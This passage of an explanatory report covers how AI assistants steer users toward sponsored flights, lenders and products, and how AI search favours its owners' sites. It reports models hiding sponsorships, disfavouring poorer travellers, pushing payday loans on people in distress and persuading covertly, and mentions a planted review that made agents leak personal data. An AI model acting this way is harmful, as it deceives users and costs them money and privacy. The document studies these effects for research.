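Wu and colleagues report no trials without the sponsor instruction, so they did not measure steering in the strict sense, as a difference between two probabilities. Still, many models seem unlikely to pick a randomly chosen airline at double the price without that instruction.

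### Richer and poorer travellers

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to richer travellers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6%. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper gives conflicting figures for Gemini. Those in its appendix, 65% for richer travellers and 8% for poorer ones, fit the gap and the average in the table.

Money may not explain the whole gap. The richer travellers were surgeons, lawyers and executives who were mostly going to Mumbai for a concert, a holiday or a visit to friends. The poorer ones worked in warehouses or fast food, and were going because a relative needed care or a landlord had called about an urgent problem. A model might treat an emergency differently from a holiday, whatever the traveller earns.

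In a further experiment, the researchers therefore gave the models explicit sums. The traveller had between $400 and $200,000, and the website earned a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% on a sponsored ticket. They then fitted a regression to estimate how much each side's interest affected the choice:

log-odds of recommending the sponsor = a + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

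Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The β term is the traveller's loss as a share of their wealth. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but under 0.4% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. The γ term is the website's gain, which for a $1,350 ticket is $13.50 at a 1% commission and $270 at 20%. The researchers divided both terms by their standard deviations to make β and γ comparable. The constant a measures how readily a model recommends the sponsor when both terms are at their average values, and the paper's tables give it as a probability.

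For GPT-5.1 with reasoning, the starting probability of a sponsored recommendation is 33%, β is 0.81 and γ is 0.35. Reducing the traveller's loss by one standard deviation raises that probability to about 53%, while increasing the commission by one standard deviation raises it to only 41%. In most models, as in this one, the traveller's wealth mattered more than the website's commission.

The regression can't show whether a high β reflects concern for the user or a motive to earn commission. A salesperson who cared only about commission would also offer the expensive ticket to the person who can afford it, because a customer who can't pay brings in nothing. The regression also fits many of the models poorly, so wealth and commission leave most of the variation in their choices unexplained.

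When travellers could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one in 21.4% of trials on average. When travellers couldn't afford either flight, the rate was 31.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning, recommended the sponsored flight to 93% of the poorer travellers who couldn't afford either flight.

### After the user has decided

In a second experiment, the traveller named the cheaper airline and asked to book it. The most helpful response would be to book the ticket, but every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight instead. (The paper's text gives lower rates for Claude than its table of results does.)

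Users might welcome an unrequested alternative if it were better. The sponsors were random, so honest descriptions would favour the sponsored flight over the requested one at most half the time, even before considering the price. When Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the requested one about 95% of the time.

The models did not invent facts about either flight, and most of the newer ones stated the price. But on average, the models left out the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. If a company did this with real customers, it could break American rules on deceptive advertising. Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended the sponsor least often of the four models in the table, was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. Grok, which recommended the sponsor most often, also disclosed the sponsorship most often.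 A company that chose a model by its score on one of these tests could therefore get one that does badly on another.

### Tutors and payday lenders

The last two conflicts used a different instruction, which told a general assistant to promote its sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit".

Some users asked for help with a maths problem, and the sponsors were the study services Chegg, Brainly and Photomath. Every model tried to solve the problem itself rather than withhold help to send the user to a sponsor. Several then advertised a service that the user no longer needed. Reasoning raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash did this from 13% to 74%.

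In the other test, users were short of money. Some couldn't pay the rent, some needed insulin for a younger brother, and some had gambled away their savings. The sponsors were Advance America and SpeedyCash, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost. All the models in this test except Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at least 60% of trials, and when GPT-5 Mini used little reasoning, it did so in every trial.

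### What a replication found

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It ran 100 trials per model in each experiment, mixing the conditions at random.

The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to richer travellers, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. When the open-weight models brought up a sponsored flight unasked, they did not disclose the sponsorship 72% of the time, close to the original average.

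The replication supports a weaker version of the main result. Only three of its 12 models recommended the sponsor more than half the time, compared with 18 of the original 23. Many of the new models are small, which may explain part of the difference. Both teams used a language model to score the replies, and the results also depend on which one is used. When Maier and colleagues had three models score the same thousand replies, the average rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large differences between the chatbots tested.

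Maier and colleagues also describe three mistakes in their own first attempt, each of which moved a result by tens of percentage points:

- They limited the judge's answer to 64 tokens. A judge that reasons first used up this allowance and returned nothing, so the software marked every reply as unclear. The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7% instead of roughly 65%.
- Some models put their answers in a data field meant for reasoning. The software saved these replies as blank and never judged them, which lowered the rate at which models seemed to bring up the sponsored flight.
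- The judge could read the models' private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared because the models were repeating their instructions. It counted this as telling the user, so non-disclosure came out at 3% instead of about 96%.

Maier and colleagues argue that a careful reader of the original paper could have made all three errors, because the paper describes the experiments but not the details of the software. Wu and colleagues' code did not contain these errors.

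The replicators also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo specific figures for the commission and the traveller's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by 5 percentage points or less, and not always upward. The rate rose by about 80 points when the traveller's wealth was raised from $500 to $200,000. Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, when the traveller became able to afford the ticket.

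One result reported as matching the original study appears to differ from it by about 17 percentage points. Maier and colleagues compared their constant of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 with the original 0.86, but their figure is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%, whereas the 0.86 appears to be a probability already.

In their most alarming result, the researchers counted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as promoting payday lenders in 200 of 200 trials, and the ten open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. But their software counted any reply that named one of the lenders or contained a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning to avoid payday loans would count as promotion. The researchers read 30 random replies and estimated that such cases made up less than 2%. That sample is too small to establish the estimate, because even with no false positives in 30 replies, the true rate could be nearly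 10%. The models probably did mention the lenders in most replies, but the 200 of 200 figure counts mentions, which may not all be promotion.

### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues then tested whether a traveller's own request could reduce the steering. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the operator's instruction in place. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

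| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

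The request that worked best asked for a table and also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The instruction to pick the cheapest flight cut the rate among open-weight models to 2.4% on its own. The researchers didn't test a request for a table alone, so the table may have added little, although the paper's title credits it.

They also compare the user's request with an operator's instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, which lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, and conclude that the user can do more than the operator. But the user's request named a rule for choosing and the operator's instruction did not, so the comparison isn't like for like. An operator could presumably get a similar result by telling the model to recommend the cheapest suitable flight.

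Asking for a comparison is still sensible, since it takes little effort and shows the user the alternatives. It works best when the options differ in something easy to list, such as price. Therapists or mattresses would be harder to judge from a table. The model can list only the flights it has received, so asking doesn't help if the operator has already removed the cheaper ones. Someone who urgently needs money for insulin may also not think to ask for a table of lenders.

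### Is this just obedience?

The travel writer Gary Leff was unimpressed by the original experiment in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* (2026). He wrote that the result seems to be "LLMs follow instructions", which he considered good for AI safety. He added that the more expensive flight on this route is sometimes the better one, and that the researchers treated the lowest price as the user's only interest.

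The complaint about price is partly fair for any single traveller, but it can't explain the overall result. The sponsors were chosen at random, so Emirates was as likely to be the expensive option as Royal Air Maroc.

Obedience is a better explanation. A business has a legitimate say in what its assistant promotes, as a shop does with its staff, and few businesses would build on a model that ignored their instructions. Some of the evidence also supports Leff. If GPT-3.5 had been favouring its operator's profit, the size of the commission should have affected its answers, but raising it from 1% to 20% made little difference. The models also stopped favouring the sponsor almost at once when the user told them to disregard the instruction. Both results suggest that the models were responding to the instruction rather than to the commission.

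But obedience alone doesn't explain several of the results. Nobody told the models to avoid mentioning the sponsorship or to treat rich and poor travellers differently. The instruction in the payday-loan test allowed promotion only when the user would benefit, so a model that followed it carefully would have kept the lenders out of most answers, as Claude did. The other models either ignored the condition or treated an expensive loan as beneficial to someone with gambling losses.

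In one test, Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it far more, often in over 90% of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus, answering without reasoning, recommended the sponsor much less even when the added sentence told it to serve only the website. Neither reaction seems to follow the instructions, and the paper doesn't explain either one.

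The instruction was also open to interpretation. A model could display sponsored flights first and still recommend the cheaper one, as a good human agent might. Given the same short instruction, Grok recommended the sponsor about three times as often as Claude. An operator that switches models but keeps the same prompt could therefore change how much its customers pay, perhaps without noticing.

"Bias" is thus a misleading word for the main result if it suggests that the models favour advertisers without being told to. The distinction matters little to the traveller, though. A booking site whose prompt makes its assistant recommend a flight at twice the price is steering its customers, even if the model is only following instructions. The objection does affect who is responsible, and Wu and colleagues themselves argue that websites should be responsible for their chatbots' behaviour, along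 with the companies that supply the models.

These experiments provide no evidence that any deployed assistant carries such an instruction. Pouryousef and colleagues note that studies of this kind test only ads that researchers designed. OpenAI sells ad space below ChatGPT's answers, separate from the answers themselves, and Leff quotes Sam Altman as saying that taking payment to put a worse hotel above a better one would probably be "catastrophic" for users' relationship with ChatGPT. A travel site or shop that builds its own assistant on someone else's model seems more likely to use such an instruction, because it writes its own system prompt, which its customers can't read, and may already earn commissions.

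### Whom the assistant works for

Whether a model should favour sponsors when told to depends partly on whom the user thinks it represents. People expect an airline's chatbot to sell that airline's tickets. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should stay neutral between sellers, and that a merchant who wants a salesperson should run a separate agent with a disclosed commercial role. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicted that the first successful agents would mostly follow the business logic of the companies that control them.

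The role assigned to a chatbot may affect what it recommends. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma (2026) that varied which party an AI shopping agent represented. Their paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*, is subtitled "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". If telling a model that it works for the shop has a similar effect to telling it to favour sponsors, an operator might not need to mention favouring them.

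Agents that work for the buyer seem fairly resistant to ordinary sponsored labels. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models released between August 2025 and August 2026. The agents had to book or buy things for a user who wanted the cheapest option that met a stated requirement. In some runs, the booking platform moved an option that cost 10 to 25% more to the top of the list and labelled it "Sponsored" and "Best match for you". This changed the agents' choices only slightly.

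The user gave Liu's agents a clear rule, and no operator told them to favour anyone, so the result is compatible with the flight experiments. Text that gave the agents orders was more effective than a label. When a planted customer review told AI assistants to include the user's personal details in the booking, the details reached the seller in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review.

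The models in Wu and colleagues' table all date from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Li tested a newer one, GPT-6 Sol, in September 2026, but on a subtler task. The model asked a simulated buyer one question about two products. A separate recommender then used the buyer's honest answer to choose a product, without knowing which one had a sponsor.

When the questioner had a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). The rate was the same when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but that it should remain helpful. The rate rose to 70% when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's best feature and avoid the rival's. Under that instruction, the buyer ended up with a worse product than after a neutral question in 12 of the 40 cases, and with a better one in none.

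The mild instruction had no effect on GPT-6 Sol, which is slightly reassuring, but this doesn't show that the model would resist the prompt in the flight test. Li's instruction mentioned the platform's interest without asking the model to favour anyone. The products, prices and buyers were also invented, and all 40 cases followed the same simple pattern.

Under the explicit instruction, a sponsor could gain without any change to the recommender. Suppose the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, the rival pair is better at something the buyer cares about more than comfort, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, the buyer truthfully answers comfort, and the recommender picks the sponsored pair. When another language model checked 20 recommendations made after such questions, it rated all of them consistent with the buyer's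 answers. It detected the problem only when it also had to judge whether the question had covered the real trade-off between the products.

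## How AI search picks its sources, and when that favours the owner

A company can also profit from unpaid links that lead to its own or its partners' pages. Journalists measured such links in ordinary search engines before AI answers became common.

### The record of ordinary search engines

In 2004 Google's co-founder Larry Page said the company wanted to "get you out of Google and to the right place". *How We Analyzed Google's Search Results* (2020), by The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology companies, measured how much of a results page led out of Google. Its reporters ran 15,269 searches on a simulated iPhone. Links to Google's own services, together with text that Google displayed without a link, filled 41% of the first page and 62.6% of the first screen, the part visible without scrolling. Other websites had 44.8% of the page but only 19.2% of the first screen.

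Google objected that the reporters had searched for trending topics, which bring up more answer boxes than ordinary searches, and that quick facts help users. Both points have some merit. The share of a page that Google gives to its own content indicates how much attention it keeps for itself, but doesn't show what a search engine without Google's other businesses would have displayed.

The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021) came closer to measuring steering, because the reporters could compare products by their ratings and number of reviews. They examined 3,492 popular searches that returned at least one of Amazon's own brands or exclusive products on the first page. These products made up 5.8% of the listings but had the top place in 19.5% of the searches. Amazon had sold the top place to an advertiser in another 59.7%, so its own brands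 and exclusive products took nearly half of the unsold top places.

Amazon often ranked its own brands above competitors with better ratings and more reviews. When the reporters trained software to predict which product would come first, it was right 70% of the time using only whether Amazon owned the brand. They couldn't control for price. Amazon denied favouring its brands and called most of the listings "merchandising placements", not search results. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission made the same accusation in an antitrust suit, according to The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023).

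### From question to citation

An AI answer gives the search tool's owner more places to intervene than a list of links does. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) measured several of them. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet every day for 90 days, then replayed the questions through the APIs to see what ChatGPT searched for and which pages it found. They used small, cheap models, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

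AI search first rewrites the user's question. ChatGPT turned each question into about four short queries, and 28% of those queries contained a brand that the user hadn't named. An owner could have the model add the owner's product or a partner's to these queries, and the user would see only the answer.

Next, the software looks for matching pages in an index, a searchable store of web pages. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Whoever runs the index decides which pages to include and how to rank them. An owner that also has a video site or social network can search that platform's content more thoroughly than a rival can.

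A lack of access or a licence then rules out some sources. Publishers can ask AI companies to keep their crawlers (programs that collect web pages) off their sites, or sell them a licence to paywalled articles. An owner may favour content it has already paid for, or disadvantage publishers that refuse.

The software then puts the remaining text in order for the model to read. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that came first in its own ranking and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. Position alone explains some of this difference. When Chen and Koudas shuffled eight sources, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers if it came first and in 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. OpenAI could therefore raise a partner's citations by moving its pages up the list, without instructing the model to favour them.

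While writing, the model can also draw on what it learned in training. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited contained that name. An owner could favour a product at this step without leaving a trace in the links.

The owner decides which links to display. Google's AI Overviews show three sources and put the rest behind a button. A link can also lead to one of the owner's other pages instead of an outside website.

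### Google's answers and Google's pages

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for Google, with its ordinary search results as the baseline. The researchers ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and recorded the sources in Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both AI systems were significantly more likely than ordinary search to use Google-owned sites. AI Overviews cited google.com and youtube.com more often than ordinary search did, and most other large websites less often. Gemini also used YouTube more than ordinary search did, but the increase was smaller.

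The questions were the same, so differences in what people asked can't explain the result. But ordinary search is also a Google product and may already favour Google. The comparison shows that Google's AI systems favour Google more than its list of links does, though it doesn't show how far either is from neutral.

Companies that sell tools for tracking AI citations have published much larger counts for Google's conversational AI Mode. *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?* (Deda, 2026) analysed 1.32 million citations from 68,313 searches on February 12, 2026. Google.com accounted for 17.4% of them, up from 5.7% in June 2025, and was the most cited site in 19 of 20 subject areas. Its share was 53% in travel and 5% in finance.

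Where those links lead is better evidence of motive than their total. In June 2025 nearly all of them led to Google Business Profiles, which show a business's opening hours, photos and reviews. By February, 59% led to a page of Google search results. As a share of all citations, business profiles rose only from about 5.6% to 6.3%, while results pages rose from zero to about 10%. Someone looking for a restaurant may well want its profile. It is harder to see how a page of search results supports a statement in an answer, although it does give the user other sites to choose from. It also gives Google another page on which to show ads.

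Other trackers disagree about the size of the effect. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Is Citing More Google-Hosted Pages* reports data from the company Profound, in which google.com's share of citations rose 8.4-fold between April 15 and June 30, making it the second most cited site. A site in second place has less than half of all citations, so google.com's April share must have been below 6%, far from Deda's 17% in February. Profound also attributes the growth to business profiles and product cards, and little of it to links to results pages. In July, data from a third company, Ahrefs, put YouTube first and google.com behind Reddit and Facebook, according to SEO-DAY's *Top 50 citation sources in Google AI Mode 2026* (2026). The three companies tracked different searches, so the general finding that Google cites itself a lot is safer to rely on than any one percentage.

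How often YouTube appears also varies among Google's own products. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked 117 real shopping questions three times each in September 2026. YouTube appeared in 30% of the AI Overviews that had sources, but in 6.9% of the Gemini app's answers that had sources. Reddit, which Google doesn't own but has a data agreement with, appeared in 35% of the AI Overviews. If Google had a company-wide policy of promoting YouTube, YouTube would probably appear more often in the Gemini app. The two products may simply search in different ways.

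### X, Grokipedia and Meta's platforms

Grok cites Musk's social network X heavily. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia, its next most common source, 12,507 times. Perplexity's most cited source was Wikipedia, and X ranked much lower.

However, people who use Grok inside X may ask more questions about posts there, and the collection doesn't contain the same questions for both assistants. Grok may also be able to search posts that Perplexity can't. The count shows that Grok's users mostly see links to X, but not how many of those links they would see if xAI and X had different owners.

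According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Musk's company xAI launched its own encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, and Grok writes its articles and chooses their citations. If Grok cites Grokipedia, a user who follows the link to check the answer finds an article that Grok also wrote.

A count of such links would not by itself prove favouritism. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of the US Congress and losing candidates were known for, Gemini relied on Grokipedia more than ordinary Google Search did, although Grokipedia belongs to a competitor. AI systems may rely on a site because of what it offers, such as an article on every minor politician, regardless of who owns it.

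Meta has a similar opportunity to send users of Meta AI to Facebook and Instagram, but the audits by Grossman and colleagues and by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't test Meta AI. Comparing it with Gemini would be misleading, because Facebook and Instagram block the crawler setting that Google uses for Gemini. Gemini never cited either platform in Grossman and colleagues' test, and Meta AI could cite them far more often simply because it is allowed to read them.

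### What a link is worth

Publishers earn money from visitors by showing ads or selling subscriptions. If a newspaper gets a million visits a month from Google and earns 2 cents from each, a 10% fall in those visits would cut its monthly income from them from $20,000 to $18,000. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which visits from Google Search fell by a median of 10% year on year during eight weeks in mid-2025.

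A link's position also affects how many clicks it gets. The head of SpanishDict, a dictionary site, told The Markup (2020) that the site gets 80% of the clicks when Google lists it first. An answer above the links can take away many of those clicks. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, says that people are almost half as likely to click on a news link when an AI Overview is present, and that publishers expect to lose 43% of their search traffic within three years.

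Publishers have an interest in stressing such losses, since many want AI companies to pay them. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, disputes reports of falling traffic and says the AI tools send higher-quality visitors, according to *Google's AI Search Results Love to Refer You Back to Google* (2026). Citation counts can't resolve this dispute because they don't record who clicked.

A visible link has market value even if nobody has paid for it, and an AI company can use it as payment.

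### Do licensed publishers get more links?

Advertisers pay for placement, but in a licensing deal the AI company pays the publisher for its articles. If the company also promises prominent links, it may be able to offer less money. An early example was OpenAI's agreement with Axel Springer, the German owner of Welt, Bild, Politico and Business Insider. Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023) noted that this was the first time OpenAI had described how ChatGPT would credit publishers. According to an anonymous source in a news report quoted in *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the articles would get a "favorable position" in ChatGPT's search results.

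OpenAI has since signed about 40 licensing deals. Press Gazette, which covers the news industry, reports that the deals give partners large feature boxes in some ChatGPT answers, and that several partners have seen more visits as a result. The deals therefore appear to make ChatGPT display partners more prominently, but it is harder to establish whether they also make it more likely to choose partners' articles.

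An early hint came from Poynter (2024), a journalism institute. A writer there looked at the first 100 links ChatGPT returned in a set of searches around the 2024 American election, and only 32 led to sites without an OpenAI deal. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute warned against relying on anecdotes, but said it would not be surprising if OpenAI had promised its partners such links.

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, a much larger study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions over five weeks from ChatGPT's website and API. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Axel Springer's welt.de and bild.de received about 13% of the references on ChatGPT's website and 2% in the API. Welt.de was the most cited source on the website but ranked 61st in the API, while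 bild.de ranked fifth on the website and 158th in the API.

The API is a useful comparison because it comes from the same company and was asked the same questions, but licensing isn't the only way it differs from the ChatGPT website. The website cited well-known outlets more often in general. The share of public broadcasters nearly tripled, from 12.2% in the API to 34.6% on the website, while Axel Springer's share rose more than sixfold. A general preference for mainstream news therefore explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

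The remainder could arise because OpenAI ranks its partner's articles higher, or because its licence lets the website read Axel Springer articles that the API can't. A reader sees the same links either way, but a competing publisher could overcome the access problem by making its articles free.

Free access alone doesn't seem to explain which sources AI systems cite. Fink & Fuchs' *The New Gatekeepers*, a German PR agency's summary of another study, says that AI systems often cite outlets without paywalls, such as Deutschlandfunk. But ChatGPT cited Welt.de more often than the rest of its top ten sources combined. The original study suggests the partnership as one possible reason.

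British results are less clear. IPPR put 100 news questions to four AI tools and found the Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and the Telegraph in 4%. But the Guardian was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%, so OpenAI's licence can't be the whole explanation. According to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, some publishers, including the Guardian, have agreements with various AI companies, and a deal with Google might have had a similar effect. OpenAI told City AM that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources relevant to the question.

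The effect of refusing access is easier to see. The BBC, which blocks OpenAI, appeared in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers but in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never used 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, CNN and Reuters, that Google Search and AI Overviews both used regularly. All 21 had opted out of Gemini through a setting called Google-Extended.

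Those publishers made that choice themselves, and Google respected it. The result for AI Overviews is more troubling, because sites that had opted out of Gemini were also less likely to appear there than in ordinary results, even after the researchers accounted for the sites' popularity and subject. Google says that the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, and that a site can leave them only by leaving Google Search altogether. The difference could be a penalty for opting out, or it could come from something else these sites share, such as paywalls.

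### Popularity and familiar names

An assistant can favour some companies heavily without any benefit to its owner. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) covers 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. Among 1,176 brands, the most popular fifth received 1.4 to 2.8 times as many mentions and citations as the average brand. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in about 0.9 more answers per hundred, whether web search was on or off.

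Well-known brands may sell better products, so the researchers also had four models rank five product pages, changing only the names on one page. That page's average rank fell from 3.21 with its real brand and product names to 3.65 with invented ones. With an invented product name, a famous brand did no better than a less famous real one. The models seemed to penalize unfamiliar names more than they rewarded famous ones.

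Penalising unfamiliar brands can be rational, since a familiar name gives buyers information about reliability and service that a product page may leave out. But it puts new companies at a disadvantage with every assistant at once, whether or not the assistants sell ads.

Chen and Koudas found a similar effect in the home internet market. They gave product descriptions to ChatGPT's model, first with the brand names hidden and then with the names revealed. With the names revealed, Spectrum, a cable company, fell out of the top three in a third of the answers, while Google Fiber gained 12 percentage points. OpenAI presumably doesn't want to promote Google's internet service, so this preference must have come from what the model had learned about the brands.

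Learned preferences can also favour particular countries. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked more than 2,000 questions on ten topics, from running shoes to travel destinations. GPT and Gemini clearly favoured American brands and places, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. Commissions seem unlikely to have produced that pattern across all ten topics. The text the models learned from seems a likelier cause.

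### Pages written for AI search

Sellers and publishers also try to influence which sources AI search picks. An industry called generative engine optimization advises them on how to get AI systems to cite them, usually by adding FAQs, summary boxes or hidden labels that describe a page to software.

Much of this advice helps less than it appears to. In Chen and Koudas' data, pages with a question-and-answer block received 3.4% fewer citations than other pages of the same website, a difference that could be chance. Across all websites, pages with a block received 18.1% more citations, but popular websites use such blocks more often. A paragraph that closely matched a question people ask did help, and a typical improvement in the match (one standard deviation) went with 15.5% more citations. When Monaco and colleagues had a model rewrite product pages for AI readers without changing any facts,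 the pages gained 0.02 places out of five.

Reviews on other websites may matter more than a seller's own text. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) reports an American comparison in which 81.9% of AI search's links led to independent media and reviews, against 45.1% of Google's. But this depends on the market. For home internet, Chen and Koudas found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own sites.

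*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than pages written by people, even when the pages had the same search rank. If each model favoured text it had generated, its owner would benefit automatically. Grok, for example, would tend to cite Grokipedia, and shops would have a reason to write their product pages with the same model as the assistant they wanted to be cited by.

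Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for a preference for model-written text in data from an earlier experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models had each chosen between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. All five chose the model-written descriptions more often. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

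The models did not detectably favour their own writing. After allowing for how persuasive each writer was and how often each judge chose model-written text in general, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a preference of about 3.4 points, but not a much smaller one. It also used models that are out of date, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

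### Telling favouritism from the other causes

The same comparison would work for platforms. Suppose researchers put identical questions to Grok and Gemini. Grok cites X in 40% of its answers and YouTube in 20%, while Gemini cites X in 15% and YouTube in 45%. On average, each assistant cites its owner's platform in 42.5% of answers and the other platform in 17.5%. The popularity of X or YouTube can't explain the 25-point gap, because it would affect both assistants' citations. Different access could explain it if X let only Grok search its posts, though keeping rivals out would itself be a business decision.

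Another approach is to compare copies of the same content hosted on different sites. The Wall Street Journal searched Google for the exact titles of videos posted both on YouTube and on Dailymotion, Facebook or Twitch. The YouTube copies overwhelmingly came first, although Google denied giving them any preference. A fair version of this test would use copies with similar numbers of views and links, since these could also raise a video's ranking.

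Researchers could test whether licensing deals affect citations by recording how often ChatGPT cites a newspaper before and after a deal starts or ends, and comparing the change with that at similar newspapers without a deal. They would need this comparison because citations shift a great deal on their own. When Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website, only 14% of the differences in how often ChatGPT cited them in one fortnight remained ten weeks later.

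## Whether users notice paid influence, and how much it moves them

Researchers can look for favouritism by comparing thousands of answers, but a user usually has only one and must judge from its wording whether somebody paid to influence it. In experiments, most people don't notice paid influence in a chatbot's prose, and a chatbot told to sell can roughly triple the share of people who choose a sponsored product.

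### What people chose

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book if sponsorship had no influence. The study measures steering against that baseline.

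One group used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and displayed its suggestions in a row.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's row, neutral descriptions, no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
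| Chatbot with instructions to persuade, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, but 80% of the books those people named were sponsored.

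Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they did this. In the flight experiments, where the instruction was milder, models differed widely.

The chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation and described them in 67 more words on average. But the tactics most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing those books briefly and flatly. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each customer.

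Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions, and the researchers infer that the chatbot had created real conviction. This is a weak test because about two thirds of participants took the dollar, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, so few can have wanted their choice very much. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by about 1 point in the search condition.

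Participants made real choices but didn't spend their own money. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up online, which ordinary shoppers can do. The effect might be smaller for a flight or a mattress, where people have more reason to compare. But it might be larger with real advertisers, who would target the customers most likely to want their products, whereas the sponsors here were random.

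### What people noticed and said they liked

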